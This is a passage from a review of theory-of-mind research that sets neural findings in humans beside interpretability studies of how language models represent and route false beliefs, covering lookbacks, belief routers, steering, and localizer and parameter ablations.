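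Fifteen people read the stories that most of these studies had used, one word at a time. They read the photograph stories more slowly and took longer to answer questions about them. The hardest questions were about what the photograph showed, and these were the only ones that people with a larger working memory answered more accurately (r = 0.53, p = 0.04). That correlation is weak evidence because it was one of four tests of accuracy in 15 people, and the experiment did not measure brain activity. It is better established that the photograph stories are harder. But the objection does not obviously apply to the comparison between what people want and what they look like, which contains no photographs.

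Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a Weak but Reliable Processing Advantage for False Beliefs*, removed the differences in wording. Their participants watched a video in which a woman puts a gift in a drawer, photographs it and leaves. A man then either puts the gift back in the same drawer or moves it to the other one. An icon indicated whether to answer according to the woman's belief or the photograph. Over four experiments, the 136 adults answered 63 milliseconds faster for false beliefs than for outdated photographs (1,035 against 1,098). When the gift stayed in the same drawer, response times were nearly equal, at 936 for beliefs and 931 for photographs. People therefore seem to process false beliefs slightly more efficiently, but the researchers can't rule out that this comes from a lifetime of practice.

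A separate objection is that the right TPJ also becomes active when people redirect their attention. Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, argues against the claim that the region serves only to attribute beliefs. *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind* still describes the debate as ongoing. It cites a meta-analysis in which the front of the right TPJ was involved in both attention and theory of mind, while the back seemed to be involved only in theory of mind, particularly in false-belief tasks.

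Even if the TPJ does specialise in minds, it would not correspond to the model's divergence heads. According to Sahin and colleagues, a 2022 study by Bio and others found that activity patterns in the right TPJ reflect what another person believes but not whether the belief is true. The heads instead reflect whether a record is up to date and carry little information about its content.

The argument about memory load could apply to the neurons that distinguished belief questions from photograph questions, although the patients did equally well on both and answered photograph questions only about a tenth of a second later, which was not a significant difference. Memory load can't easily explain why the belief classifier failed to distinguish false photographs from true ones. If false beliefs and false photographs both put more load on memory than true ones, the classifier would have had an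 additional signal that carried over from beliefs to photographs.

Scans also give evidence about the kind of tissue the wires passed through. In the frontal lobe, Saxe and Kanwisher found the peak for beliefs over photographs 28 millimetres from the site that the 2021 paper first reported. A spot that responded to descriptions of people's looks, in a less strict test, was 9 millimetres from that site. On that map, the neurons seemed closer to tissue that responds to people in general. But the later correction placed the wires farther back and to the side, and *Taking common ground into account* reports a peak for beliefs over photographs in that direction, 25 millimetres behind the original site and 12 millimetres farther to the side. People's brains vary too much for published coordinates to settle this. Scanning each patient with the belief and photograph stories before surgery would show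 whether the wires had reached a region that prefers beliefs.

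## Do the units register whose belief it is?

Suppose the jar is in the cupboard, Tom thinks it is on the table, and Mary thinks it is in a drawer. Both are wrong, so a unit that registered only that a belief is false would respond the same way to questions about either person. To answer correctly, a system has to connect the table with Tom and the drawer with Mary, and keep both separate from the cupboard, where the jar is according to its own information.

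People face the same problem when they predict what someone less well informed will do. Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues (2021) point out in *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex* that people need to use private knowledge for their own choices while leaving it out of predictions about others. In their brain scans of healthy volunteers, the medial frontal cortex appeared to have an important role in this.

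The neurons recorded in 2021 and the divergence heads that Sahin and colleagues found carry little detail about the content of a belief. Other experiments on language models provide better evidence of a link between a belief and its holder.

### How a model connects Carla with her cup

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced such a link mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt says that characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw. Bob therefore believes the bottle contains beer but has no belief about the cup, so the right answer to a question about his belief there is "unknown". The model got 95% of these questions right, compared with 1% for Llama-2-7B, which is older and much smaller.

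According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first labels the characters, containers and drinks by order. Bob, the bottle and beer are each labeled first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are labeled second. These labels, which the researchers call ordering IDs, don't depend on the words themselves, so Bob would be the second character if Carla came first.

The model then binds each set of three together by copying the labels for Bob and the bottle to the vector of the token "beer", which already holds the label "first drink". In the same way, it copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the vector of "coffee".

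Now suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The words "Carla" and "cup" in the question carry the labels "second character" and "second container", and the model copies both to the last token before the answer. The same pair of labels is now in two places. The copy at the last token acts as a pointer, and the copy at "coffee" acts as an address. An attention head can match the two by computing a query vector q from the last token and a key vector k from each earlier token. It gives each earlier token a weight proportional to

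exp(q · k / √d),

where d is the number of entries in q and k. The weight is large where pointer and address match, so the head picks out "coffee" and brings back the label next to the address, "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this operation a lookback. A second lookback uses "second drink" as its pointer and fetches the word "coffee".

This indirect method makes sense because the model processes the story before the question. The question could be about either Bob or Carla, so it is useful to attach an address to each drink and look one up later.

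The researchers tested this account by activation patching. In a second story, Carla fills the cup with tea first, and then Bob fills the bottle with another drink. The answer to the question about Carla is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the last token's vector from this run into the run on the original story, where the right answer is "coffee". If the vector encoded the word, the model should answer "tea". If it encoded only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The model answered "beer" when the researchers made the swap in layers 34 to 52. When they made it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore replaces the label with the word between layers 52 and 56.

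Similar swaps located the earlier steps.

| Vectors replaced | Layers where the answer changed as predicted | What the vectors hold there |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers in the story | 20–34 | Their order labels |
| The two drinks in the story | 33–38 | The address and the drink's own label |
| Last token | 34–52 | The label of the right drink |
| Last token | After 56 | The word for the right drink |

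The predicted change in the first row appeared only when the researchers held the drinks' vectors fixed. Otherwise, the new labels reached both the pointer and the address, so the two still matched. The researchers found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model in which Sahin and colleagues found most of their divergence heads.

This is good evidence that the model ties content to a holder, because the character's label is part of the address. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, because no character in the restaurant ever holds a false one. Each container gets only one drink, and the characters either know what it is or have no belief about it. The same lookup could also answer a question about what Carla poured into the cup, but the researchers did not test this. They present the lookback as a pattern that models use for many kinds of reasoning.

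They also tried a few of the swaps on BigToM, an existing set of stories that includes false beliefs. The labels took effect in similar layers, but in a substantially different part of the vector. A direction that represents "second drink" in the restaurant stories may therefore represent nothing similar in other stories, so it is risky to identify belief-encoding units from a single set of stories.

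### When Bob can see Carla

Other versions of the story add two sentences: "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob now knows about the coffee, so the correct answer to the question "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The model answered 92% of questions about such stories correctly.

To find out how the sentences have this effect, Prakash and colleagues took vectors from a story in which one character can see the other and put them into a story in which that character can't. Replacing the vectors of the visibility sentences changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10 to 23, but not later. Replacing those of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Neither replacement worked alone in the layers in between, but replacing both sets of vectors together worked in every layer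 from 10 on.

One would expect this from another lookback. The model seems to give the visibility sentence its own label, keeping one copy there as an address and sending another to the question as a pointer. Between layers 24 and 31 the two copies have to match, so changing only one breaks the connection.

The researchers suspect that this lookback retrieves the order label of the character being watched, here Carla. The model would then determine Bob's belief about the cup by looking up what Carla put in it. It would not need to have stored "Bob believes the cup contains coffee" before the question. When the researchers stopped the second visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, the swaps became less effective, which fits this idea but does not prove it.

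The ability is also fragile. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three large models still solved the task when no character could see another, but none reliably solved the version with visibility sentences.

### Are beliefs stored apart from the facts?

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied conflicts between belief and reality, which the restaurant stories lack. A typical prompt is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and the model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The model has to choose between two colours, and the two statements come in random order so that it can't rely on repeating the last colour. The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Models without chat training also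 got a few worked examples, because they otherwise tended to repeat the last colour.

A model could keep "believed blue" and "really red" in two separate stores. It could also store both colours in the same way and choose between them when the question arrives. To tell these apart, the researchers replaced only a small part of a vector instead of the whole. If h is the vector in the current run and h* is the corresponding vector from another run, the new vector is

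h + P(h* − h),

where P keeps only the component that lies along a few chosen directions. A training procedure called Distributed Alignment Search finds the directions for which this swap best moves the answer to the one from the other run, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Those directions need not line up with individual coordinates, so the arbitrary choice of axes does not affect the result.

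The directions that controlled the colour in answers about Anna's belief also controlled it in answers about reality. Their effect on answers about reality was 95% as large as on answers about belief in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral and 87% in OLMo-2, compared with about 3% for random directions. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model writes both colours into a common "value slot", which doesn't mark whether a colour is believed or real.

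The models select between belief and reality at the end of the question. When completing "The cup is", they usually give the real colour, red. The researchers took a separate text in which someone holds a belief about a different object and colour, such as a house that Mary believes is green, and copied a small part of its vector to the end of "The cup is". The answer changed to "blue", Anna's colour, rather than "green" in every test on every model. The copied part had therefore switched the question from reality to belief without carrying over its own colour. Copying from a text about reality changed answers about Anna's belief to "red".

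Steele and colleagues call these parts routers. The belief router and the reality router are largely separate. Using one for the other's job achieved at most 28% of the normal effect, below the 30% limit the researchers had set before they tested Mistral and OLMo-2. The model also uses the routers without any patching. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

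So these models distinguish belief from reality mainly by how they route information, not how they store it. However, a classifier trained on the colour word's vector in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perfectly identified whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. This information is not in the part of the vector that determines the colour of the answer. A researcher with only a classifier might well have concluded that the model stores beliefs and facts separately and uses the separation to answer.

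The 2023 study would have missed a belief router, because answering a question about where Charles will look for his wallet requires one whether his belief is true or false. The closest human counterpart is the group of neurons that responded differently to questions about beliefs than to questions about photographs and other facts.

Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to infer. When the model has to infer the belief, the prompt says that Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red. Changing which painter Carol sees changed the answer in about 99% of cases, while adding a sentence about who sees what to a prompt that states the belief changed at most 5% of answers. Yet both kinds of belief end up in largely the same slot. In models without chat training, directions found with one kind had 74% to 97% of their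 usual effect on the other. Steele and colleagues suggest that the lookback fills the slot when the model has to infer a belief.

These experiments still don't show that a router identifies the holder of a belief. The prompts that test routing contain only one believer and one reality, so the results can't distinguish "Anna's view" from "somebody's view". In a stronger test, the cup would be red, Anna would believe it is blue and Ben would believe it is green, and researchers would try to switch an answer from Anna's colour to Ben's. One result suggests that routers may make such fine distinctions. In Qwen2.5-14B, a belief about a belief ("Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is") had its own router, which did not work for ordinary beliefs. The researchers treat this as preliminary because it comes from one model. The character label in the lookback may connect the routed belief to its holder,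 but nobody has yet shown how the labels and the routers work together.

### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

The router may not be specific to minds. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used prompts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", and others about dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations. A small set of directions trained to control one kind of context also controlled the others. On a scale where 1 means complete transfer, the three models scored between 0.71 and 0.89, and belief did not stand out from the other contexts.

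This finding parallels the results on divergence heads and goes against how linguists usually treat belief. If the jar is Mary's birthday present and the jar was on the table yesterday, then her present was on the table yesterday. But Tom can believe that the jar is on the table without believing that Mary's present is there, because he may not know that the jar is her present. Formal theories of meaning treat belief specially partly for this reason. Steele and colleagues contrast these theories with the view of the linguist Gilles Fauconnier, who thought that speakers open a "mental space" for a belief much as they do for a picture or a memory.

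The models in this second paper have only about 3 billion parameters. In the first paper, Qwen2.5 at that size could not reliably keep a belief and a conflicting fact apart in its answers, even with worked examples. The transfer between contexts could be weaker in models that handle the conflict well.

### The protagonist and the all-knowing reader

The idea that models separate their own beliefs from other people's goes back to *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024). In one of the BigToM stories it uses, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token.

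For each head, they trained one classifier to tell whether the statement was true from Noor's point of view and another to do the same for an all-knowing reader, called the oracle. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the oracle classifiers were accurate for many heads. The Noor classifiers did no better than guessing for most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy for a group in the middle layers. Some heads could be used to distinguish all four combinations of what Noor and the oracle take to be true.

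Zhu and colleagues then steered the model by adding a direction to the outputs of the most informative heads. They tested three main directions: towards "true for the protagonist", away from "true for the oracle", and towards "true for the protagonist and false for the oracle".

| Model and direction | True-belief questions | False-belief questions | Both versions of a story right |
|---|---|---|---|
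| Mistral, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, towards protagonist | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, away from oracle | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, combined direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, combined direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The protagonist direction alone had no useful effect, even though a classifier could read the protagonist's belief from the same heads. The combined direction doubled Mistral's false-belief accuracy, and the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose almost as much. It also improved Mistral's performance on other tasks, such as predicting what Noor would do next.

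DeepSeek's improvement is mostly illusory. The right answer is "almond milk" if Noor saw the swap and "oat milk" if she didn't, so a model that gets exactly one version right has usually given the same answer to both. DeepSeek did this for 46% of the stories without steering and 61% with it. Steering made it more likely to choose the milk that was no longer in the pitcher, whether or not Noor had seen the change. The direction therefore seems to make DeepSeek less likely to answer with what is actually in the pitcher, without improving how it tracks what Noor knows.

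The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* interprets the two classifiers as evidence of a distinction between self and other. It also reports that the representation of the all-knowing view stayed fairly stable when the prompt changed, while representations of other people's beliefs shifted even with changes that should not matter.

### Heads for "personal" and "attributed" belief

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that plans and runs experiments on the insides of other models. In one project, the agents looked for attention heads involved in two kinds of belief. The prompts for both begin with a false belief, such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles". The attributed-belief version continues "James thinks the final is held in", where the correct answer is Los Angeles. The personal-belief version continues "In reality,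 the final is held in", where the correct answer is New Jersey.

The agents ranked heads by how strongly small changes to their weights would affect the probability of the right answer. They left out heads that mattered for recalling facts in general, then set the highest-ranked remaining heads to zero. The clearest results come from Pythia-1B, a small model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training.

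| Heads set to zero in Pythia-1B | Attributed belief | Personal belief |
|---|---|---|
| One head in layer 4 | Fell from 86% to 34% | 71% afterwards |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | Rose to 100% | Fell from 78% to 21% |

The model chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Removing randomly chosen heads had little effect, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. The model was already good at attributed belief after 2,000 training steps, while its performance on personal belief improved slowly over the rest of the 143,000.

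Copying and recall would explain most of what Wang and colleagues call a "mechanism theory of belief". "Los Angeles" appears in the prompt, but "New Jersey" does not, so the model has to recall it from training. A head that helps repeat a place mentioned a few words earlier would raise attributed-belief scores without registering that James holds the belief. The heads for personal belief could make the model favour known facts over whatever the prompt contains, which would explain why attributed-belief scores became perfect without them. The prompts about Anna's cup avoid this problem because both colours are in the text.

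Results from other models make copying more plausible. In two small Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for attributed belief was in the first layer, where each token's vector still reflects only its own word and perhaps its position. A head there can help detect or repeat a word, but it cannot by itself determine what James thinks. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, personal belief generally depended on many heads, up to 25 in two cases.

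To separate these explanations, one could add a second believer, so that James thinks the final is in Los Angeles and Mary thinks it is in Dallas. Copying a wrong answer from the prompt would no longer be enough to answer correctly, because the prompt would contain two. If disabling the layer-4 head made the model confuse James's belief with Mary's, the head would be involved in registering whose belief it is. If the model instead answered New Jersey for both, the head would more likely be selecting between the prompt and stored knowledge.

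Wang and colleagues also tested commercial models with multiple-choice questions, without access to their internal values. GPT-5.4 answered 49% of attributed-belief questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 55%, although both almost always got the facts right. These low scores are surprising given GPT-5's near-perfect results on false-belief stories. This may be because the stories explain why a character is mistaken, whereas the questions give no reason for a false belief about a well-known fact, so the models may treat it as an error to correct.

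### What counts as the model's own belief?

The studies use "self" and "personal" for quite different things, none of which matches what the patients did in 2021.

| Study | What stands for one's own view | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jamali and colleagues, self trials | A false belief that the patient imagines having | The jar fell after you left; where will you expect to find it? |
| Zhu and colleagues | What is true in the story | The pitcher contains almond milk |
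| Steele and colleagues, on Anna's cup | What the text gives as reality | In fact the cup is red |
| Wang and colleagues, personal belief | A fact from training that the prompt contradicts | In reality, the final is held in New Jersey |
| Wang and colleagues, first-person prompts | A false belief of whoever "I" is | I believe hydrogen has atomic number 3 |

In the restaurant stories of Prakash and colleagues, the model has no view of its own. Zhu and colleagues' classifier shows only that the model tracks what is true in the story, although they treat the oracle's answers as the model's own beliefs. A bookkeeping program could track both the milk in the pitcher and Noor's information about it without either record being the program's own opinion. In the 2021 experiment, the question "Where do you think the jar is?" was a close counterpart to the oracle because it asked patients for their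 actual view. The self trials instead asked about an imagined mistake.

First-person prompts come closest to those trials because they contain a false belief and the word "I". But "I" in a prompt is usually the person typing, so "I believe hydrogen has atomic number 3" may be just another example of someone else's belief. The agents also used only prompts about James and Mary to find the belief heads. The results therefore can't show whether the same heads handle the first person.

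The human and model results are hard to compare because the human studies contrast one's own beliefs with other people's, while the reported division in models is between what somebody believes and what is true. In the patients, the neurons selective for other people's false beliefs and those selective for the patients' own imagined false beliefs overlapped about as much as chance predicts. Brain scans suggest a partial division on a larger scale. *The Neural Correlates Underlying Belief Reasoning for Self and for Others* cites a meta-analysis in which judgements about oneself more often activated the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, and judgements about others the upper part. The electrodes in the 2021 study passed only through upper regions, yet recorded about as many neurons selective for the patients' own imagined beliefs as for other people's.

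A model could also represent a belief as its own in a stricter sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions for calling a model aware of its own internal states. The model's description of a state must be accurate and must not come from reading its own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state internally before describing it. An impulse to say "love" would not be enough without some internal representation of having a thought about love. None of the belief studies tested for this. Even a perfect oracle classifier would show only that a model has registered the almond milk, not that it has registered having a view about the milk.

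A closer match to the human trials would put the model in the patient's position. One prompt would be "You see a jar on the table and leave the kitchen. The jar falls to the floor. Where will you expect to find it?", and a second would tell the same story about Tom. Researchers could check whether the directions that control the answer about Tom also control the answer about "you". This would test only how the model handles a character called "you", but the patients had to do roughly the same thing when they imagined themselves in a kitchen they had never been in.

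## Does performance depend on these units?

The neurons and coordinates in the two studies carry information about whether somebody's belief is true, but the brain or the model may not use that information to answer questions about the belief. Suppose two coordinates in a model both rise by 1 whenever a character is wrong about where his wallet is, but the later layers use only the first. The two coordinates are equally selective, and a classifier trained on either will perfectly separate true-belief trials from false-belief ones. Setting the first to zero makes the model treat every belief as true, but setting the second to zero doesn't change its answers.

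Jamali, Williams and Cai wrote that their results suggest a "role in facilitating" performance. Decoding cannot test this, because the classifier is not part of the model. The researchers fit the classifier's weights to the labels "true belief" and "false belief", and the model need not use the activity vector in the same way. The activity that the classifier used also could not have produced the models' answers, which came from a separate run.

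Their results include a counterexample, since the classifier could often sort the trials of small models that only guessed about false beliefs. A system can also depend on a unit that is not selective, as OLMo-2 depends on its belief router.

To test whether performance depends on these units, researchers have to interfere with them, and what the result shows depends on the comparisons they make. If accuracy falls, the units may have been useful for every task, or the model may not tolerate damage of that size. If accuracy holds, the model may also store the information elsewhere. The most convincing evidence would be that removing the units lowers accuracy on questions about beliefs more than removing random units does, and more than it lowers accuracy on other questions.

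### Localizers and ablation

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) introduced the usual method in *The LLM Language Network*, first released in 2024. They borrowed a localizer from brain imaging and gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. For every coordinate at every layer, they calculated how much higher its value was for the sentences, then set the top 1% to zero. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is about 1,300 of 131,072 coordinates. Mistral-7B then continued "The quick brown fox" with little more than repetitions of "fool". When they instead zeroed the same number of random coordinates, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

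The method worked much less well for social reasoning. Removing the units that a theory-of-mind localizer selected clearly impaired performance in four of the ten models but did not significantly impair it in the other six.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Their theory-of-mind localizer used 10 stories about false beliefs and 10 about outdated photographs, all from earlier brain-scanning work. They averaged each coordinate over all the tokens of a story, ranked the coordinates by a t-test and set the top 1% to zero. As controls, they zeroed the bottom 1% or a random 1%, repeating the random choice 15 times per model.

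Jamaa and colleagues measured the damage to the language models with three sets of multiple-choice questions about false beliefs. One set uses short stories much like Tom's, another uses longer stories, and the third uses conversations that characters join and leave. Removing the top units did not lower performance significantly more than removing the controls on any of the three sets. Jamaa and colleagues also chose units by comparing hard arithmetic (numbers from 100 to 200) with easy arithmetic (numbers up to 20). Removing these units hurt performance on all three sets more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

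The comparison with the bottom units is less informative than it looks. The researchers describe these units as the least activated, but they ranked units by the signed difference, so the lowest scores belong to coordinates whose values are much higher for photographs than for beliefs, not to those with similar values for both. A coordinate that falls sharply for beliefs can carry as much information as one that rises, and flipping its sign throughout the model would change no answers. The top units also failed the comparison with random units, which doesn't have this flaw.

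Twenty stories are also too few to rank more than a hundred thousand coordinates. The procedure always returns a top 1%, even if no coordinate distinguishes the stories. In that case, about 1% of the coordinates would have a t-value above 2.55 by chance.

Even a perfect ranking might have missed the units that performance depends on. The localizer compares outdated beliefs with outdated photographs, so whatever the model uses for both should largely cancel out. The heads that Sahin and colleagues patched affect answers about beliefs, but much of their contribution is shared with answers about photographs. If other models work the same way, this comparison would exclude a large part of the mechanism it is meant to find.

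Setting a coordinate to zero is also crude. If a coordinate averages 5.0 for belief stories and 4.8 for photograph stories, setting it to zero changes it by about 25 times the difference that got it selected. The model then processes values that would rarely, if ever, occur in normal use. Some coordinates have much larger values than the rest, and removing a few of those could damage a model regardless of what they respond to.

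### A larger localizer

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tried again in *On Emergent Social World Models*, using 1,400 items. GPT-5 wrote 100 items for each of 14 conditions, modelled on items from brain-scanning studies. The researchers grouped the conditions into four sets.

| Set | Items that call for theory of mind | Control items |
|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | People with false beliefs or unmet wishes | Outdated pictures and schedules, descriptions of people or things, hidden mechanical causes |
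| CommunicativeIntent | Deceitful or ironic remarks | Literal or meaningless remarks |
| GameBeliefs | Why a player in a money game acted as they did | How much money the player will have |
| MoralIntent | Knowingly harming somebody else | Accidentally harming oneself |

The researchers built eight localizers from these sets. Five pool all the items of each kind. The other three are stricter and score a unit by its smallest difference between any kind of theory-of-mind item and any kind of control. In each of 20 models, they removed the units that passed a corrected significance test, up to 1% of the total. For comparison, they removed an equal number of units that barely distinguished the items. They then tested each model on 19 to 24 sets of questions that it could answer better than chance. Some sets tested theory of mind, and others tested pragmatics, the understanding of irony, hints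 and other meanings beyond the literal words.

Averaged over all models and localizers, removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 (95% credible interval 0.14 to 0.35). If this is on the log-odds scale, as is normal for such regressions, a model that was 70% right would fall to 64.5%. Removing the comparison units instead would lower it to about 66%. The difference between the two losses is only 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11), or a little over one percentage point. The effect on pragmatics was about the same size.

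The average conceals large differences between the localizers. In the table, positive numbers are losses, and the brackets give 95% credible intervals.

| Localizer | Loss on theory of mind | Loss beyond the comparison ablation | Loss on general language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.59 (0.46 to 0.73) | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64) |
| LatentBeliefs | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.50) |
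| LatentBeliefs, strict | 0.26 (0.13 to 0.40) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.47) |
| All four sets | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.36) | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | 0.10 (−0.19 to 0.40) |
| MoralIntent | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.32) | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | 0.08 (−0.22 to 0.38) |
| CommunicativeIntent | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.28) | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.32) |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, strict | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.28) | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.09) | 0.04 (−0.26 to 0.33) |
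| CommunicativeIntent, strict | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.22) | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.02) | 0.03 (−0.27 to 0.33) |

Ablating the units hurt performance more than the comparison ablation did only in GameBeliefs and the two versions of LatentBeliefs, and only slightly more in the strict version. The overall result depends heavily on GameBeliefs, because the other seven estimates in the third column average almost exactly zero.

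GameBeliefs is also the only localizer whose units clearly mattered for general language ability. This may be because its theory-of-mind and control questions call for different kinds of answers. In one item, Ben rejects an offer of 1 Euro that Nora had meant to be 10. The theory-of-mind version asks what Ben believes, with answers such as "Nora is trying to cheat him", while the control version asks how much money he will have. The researchers measured activity at the last token before the answer, so some of the selected units may only track whether the model is about to produce a clause or a number.

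LatentBeliefs gives the better evidence for units that matter to theory of mind. Removing its units hurt theory of mind more than the comparison ablation did and caused no clear harm to language, although the interval for language includes a larger loss than the one on theory of mind. The researchers also gave 13 of the models an entity-tracking task, in which a text lists the contents of several boxes and the model has to state what one of them contains. Removing the LatentBeliefs units hurt this task more than it hurt theory of mind or pragmatics. A model has to keep track of where things are to say where Tom thinks the jar is, but tracking them doesn't require reasoning about anyone's mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right for the claim that performance depends on these units, but it is not evidence that the units are specific to minds.

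Differences in method could explain why this study found an effect and the earlier one didn't. The number of stories probably matters most. A coordinate whose average differs by half a standard deviation between the two kinds of story would typically have a t-value of about 1.1 with 10 stories of each kind, far too low to rank in the top 1%. With LatentBeliefs' 200 target and 400 control items, the t-value would be about 5.8. Measuring at the last token also avoids diluting a signal that appears only when the model is about to answer.

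The two teams also scored answers differently. Jamaa and colleagues had the models write the letter of an option, which a damaged model might fail to do for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, and their tests covered emotions and motives as well as false beliefs. A comparison across 11 models could also easily miss an extra loss of one percentage point. Researchers would have to change these features one at a time to find out which made the difference.

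### Choosing units by their effect

Both studies removed coordinates of the hidden vector, so their results depend on the model's largely arbitrary axes. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided this by working with feed-forward units. They also chose units by an estimate of their effect on the answer, not by selectivity. They wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. If a is a unit's activity on the original problem, a′ its activity on the altered one, and L the lead of the original answer in logits, the estimated effect of swapping the activity is

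(a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a.

The first factor is the difference in the unit's activity between the two problems, which is what a selectivity test measures. The second is the slope, or how much the answer changes when the unit's activity changes slightly. A unit whose activity differs greatly between the problems but whose slope is zero scores zero, because the model doesn't use the information it carries there. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the rest of the model responds linearly.

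Han and colleagues applied this to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the 0.1% of units with the largest estimated effects, replaced their activity with that from the altered problem, and tested the model on the other 45 tasks.

| Units chosen on | Loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
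| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The last row is the best evidence so far that some units in language models matter more for social reasoning than for other kinds of reasoning. However, the effect is the smallest of the four, and it provides little evidence about false beliefs because only one of the nine social tasks is about beliefs. Three are about emotions, two about relationships and interactions, two about norms and one about goals. Han and colleagues did not include stories about photographs, so the same units might also matter for outdated records other than beliefs. Their result is therefore compatible with the general-purpose divergence heads, since a model could have feed-forward units that infer how someone feels and still use a general-purpose mechanism to work out what someone has missed.

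Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, altered a model's parameters instead of its activity. They looked for the parameters to which answers on theory-of-mind tasks are most sensitive. If g is the slope of the model's error with respect to one parameter, and F is the average of g² over many examples, then changing that parameter by a small amount δ raises the error by roughly ½Fδ². The researchers took the parameters with the highest F, excluded those that also mattered for predicting ordinary text, and replaced those that remained with the average value of the other parameters in the same matrix.

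The changes affected between 0.0002% and 0.005% of each model's parameters. Average scores fell in all 14 models with a standard transformer architecture, in most cases by 6 to 23 percentage points. Random changes to the same number of parameters had almost no effect. The researchers tried 25 fractions per model and reported the one that lowered scores the most, which exaggerates the drop somewhat but can't explain such a large difference from random changes.

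The scores for individual stories are harder to reconcile with the idea that the model has parameters for theory of mind. In one kind of story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In another, James's wife moves his keys while he is out. The table shows results for two versions of the same model, the second with extra training to follow instructions.

| Story | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
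|---|---|---|
| Sam reads only the label (false belief) | 66% → 32% | 88% → 96% |
| Sam looks inside the bag (true belief) | 42% → 50% | 41% → 17% |
| James doesn't know about the move (false belief) | 48% → 20% | 68% → 64% |
| James hears about the move (true belief) | 73% → 51% | 47% → 23% |

In the second model, the damage lowered scores on the true-belief stories but hardly lowered them on the false-belief stories, and the score for Sam's false belief rose. This looks more like trouble using a late piece of information ("Sam looks inside", "his wife calls him") than a loss of the ability to attribute beliefs.

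Wu and colleagues found that the altered models were also worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most did worse on a broad test of 57 school and professional subjects. Many of the sensitive parameters affect rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating the query and key vectors that attention uses. In an unaltered model, many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token by default. The changes shifted some of that attention to irrelevant tokens such as commas.

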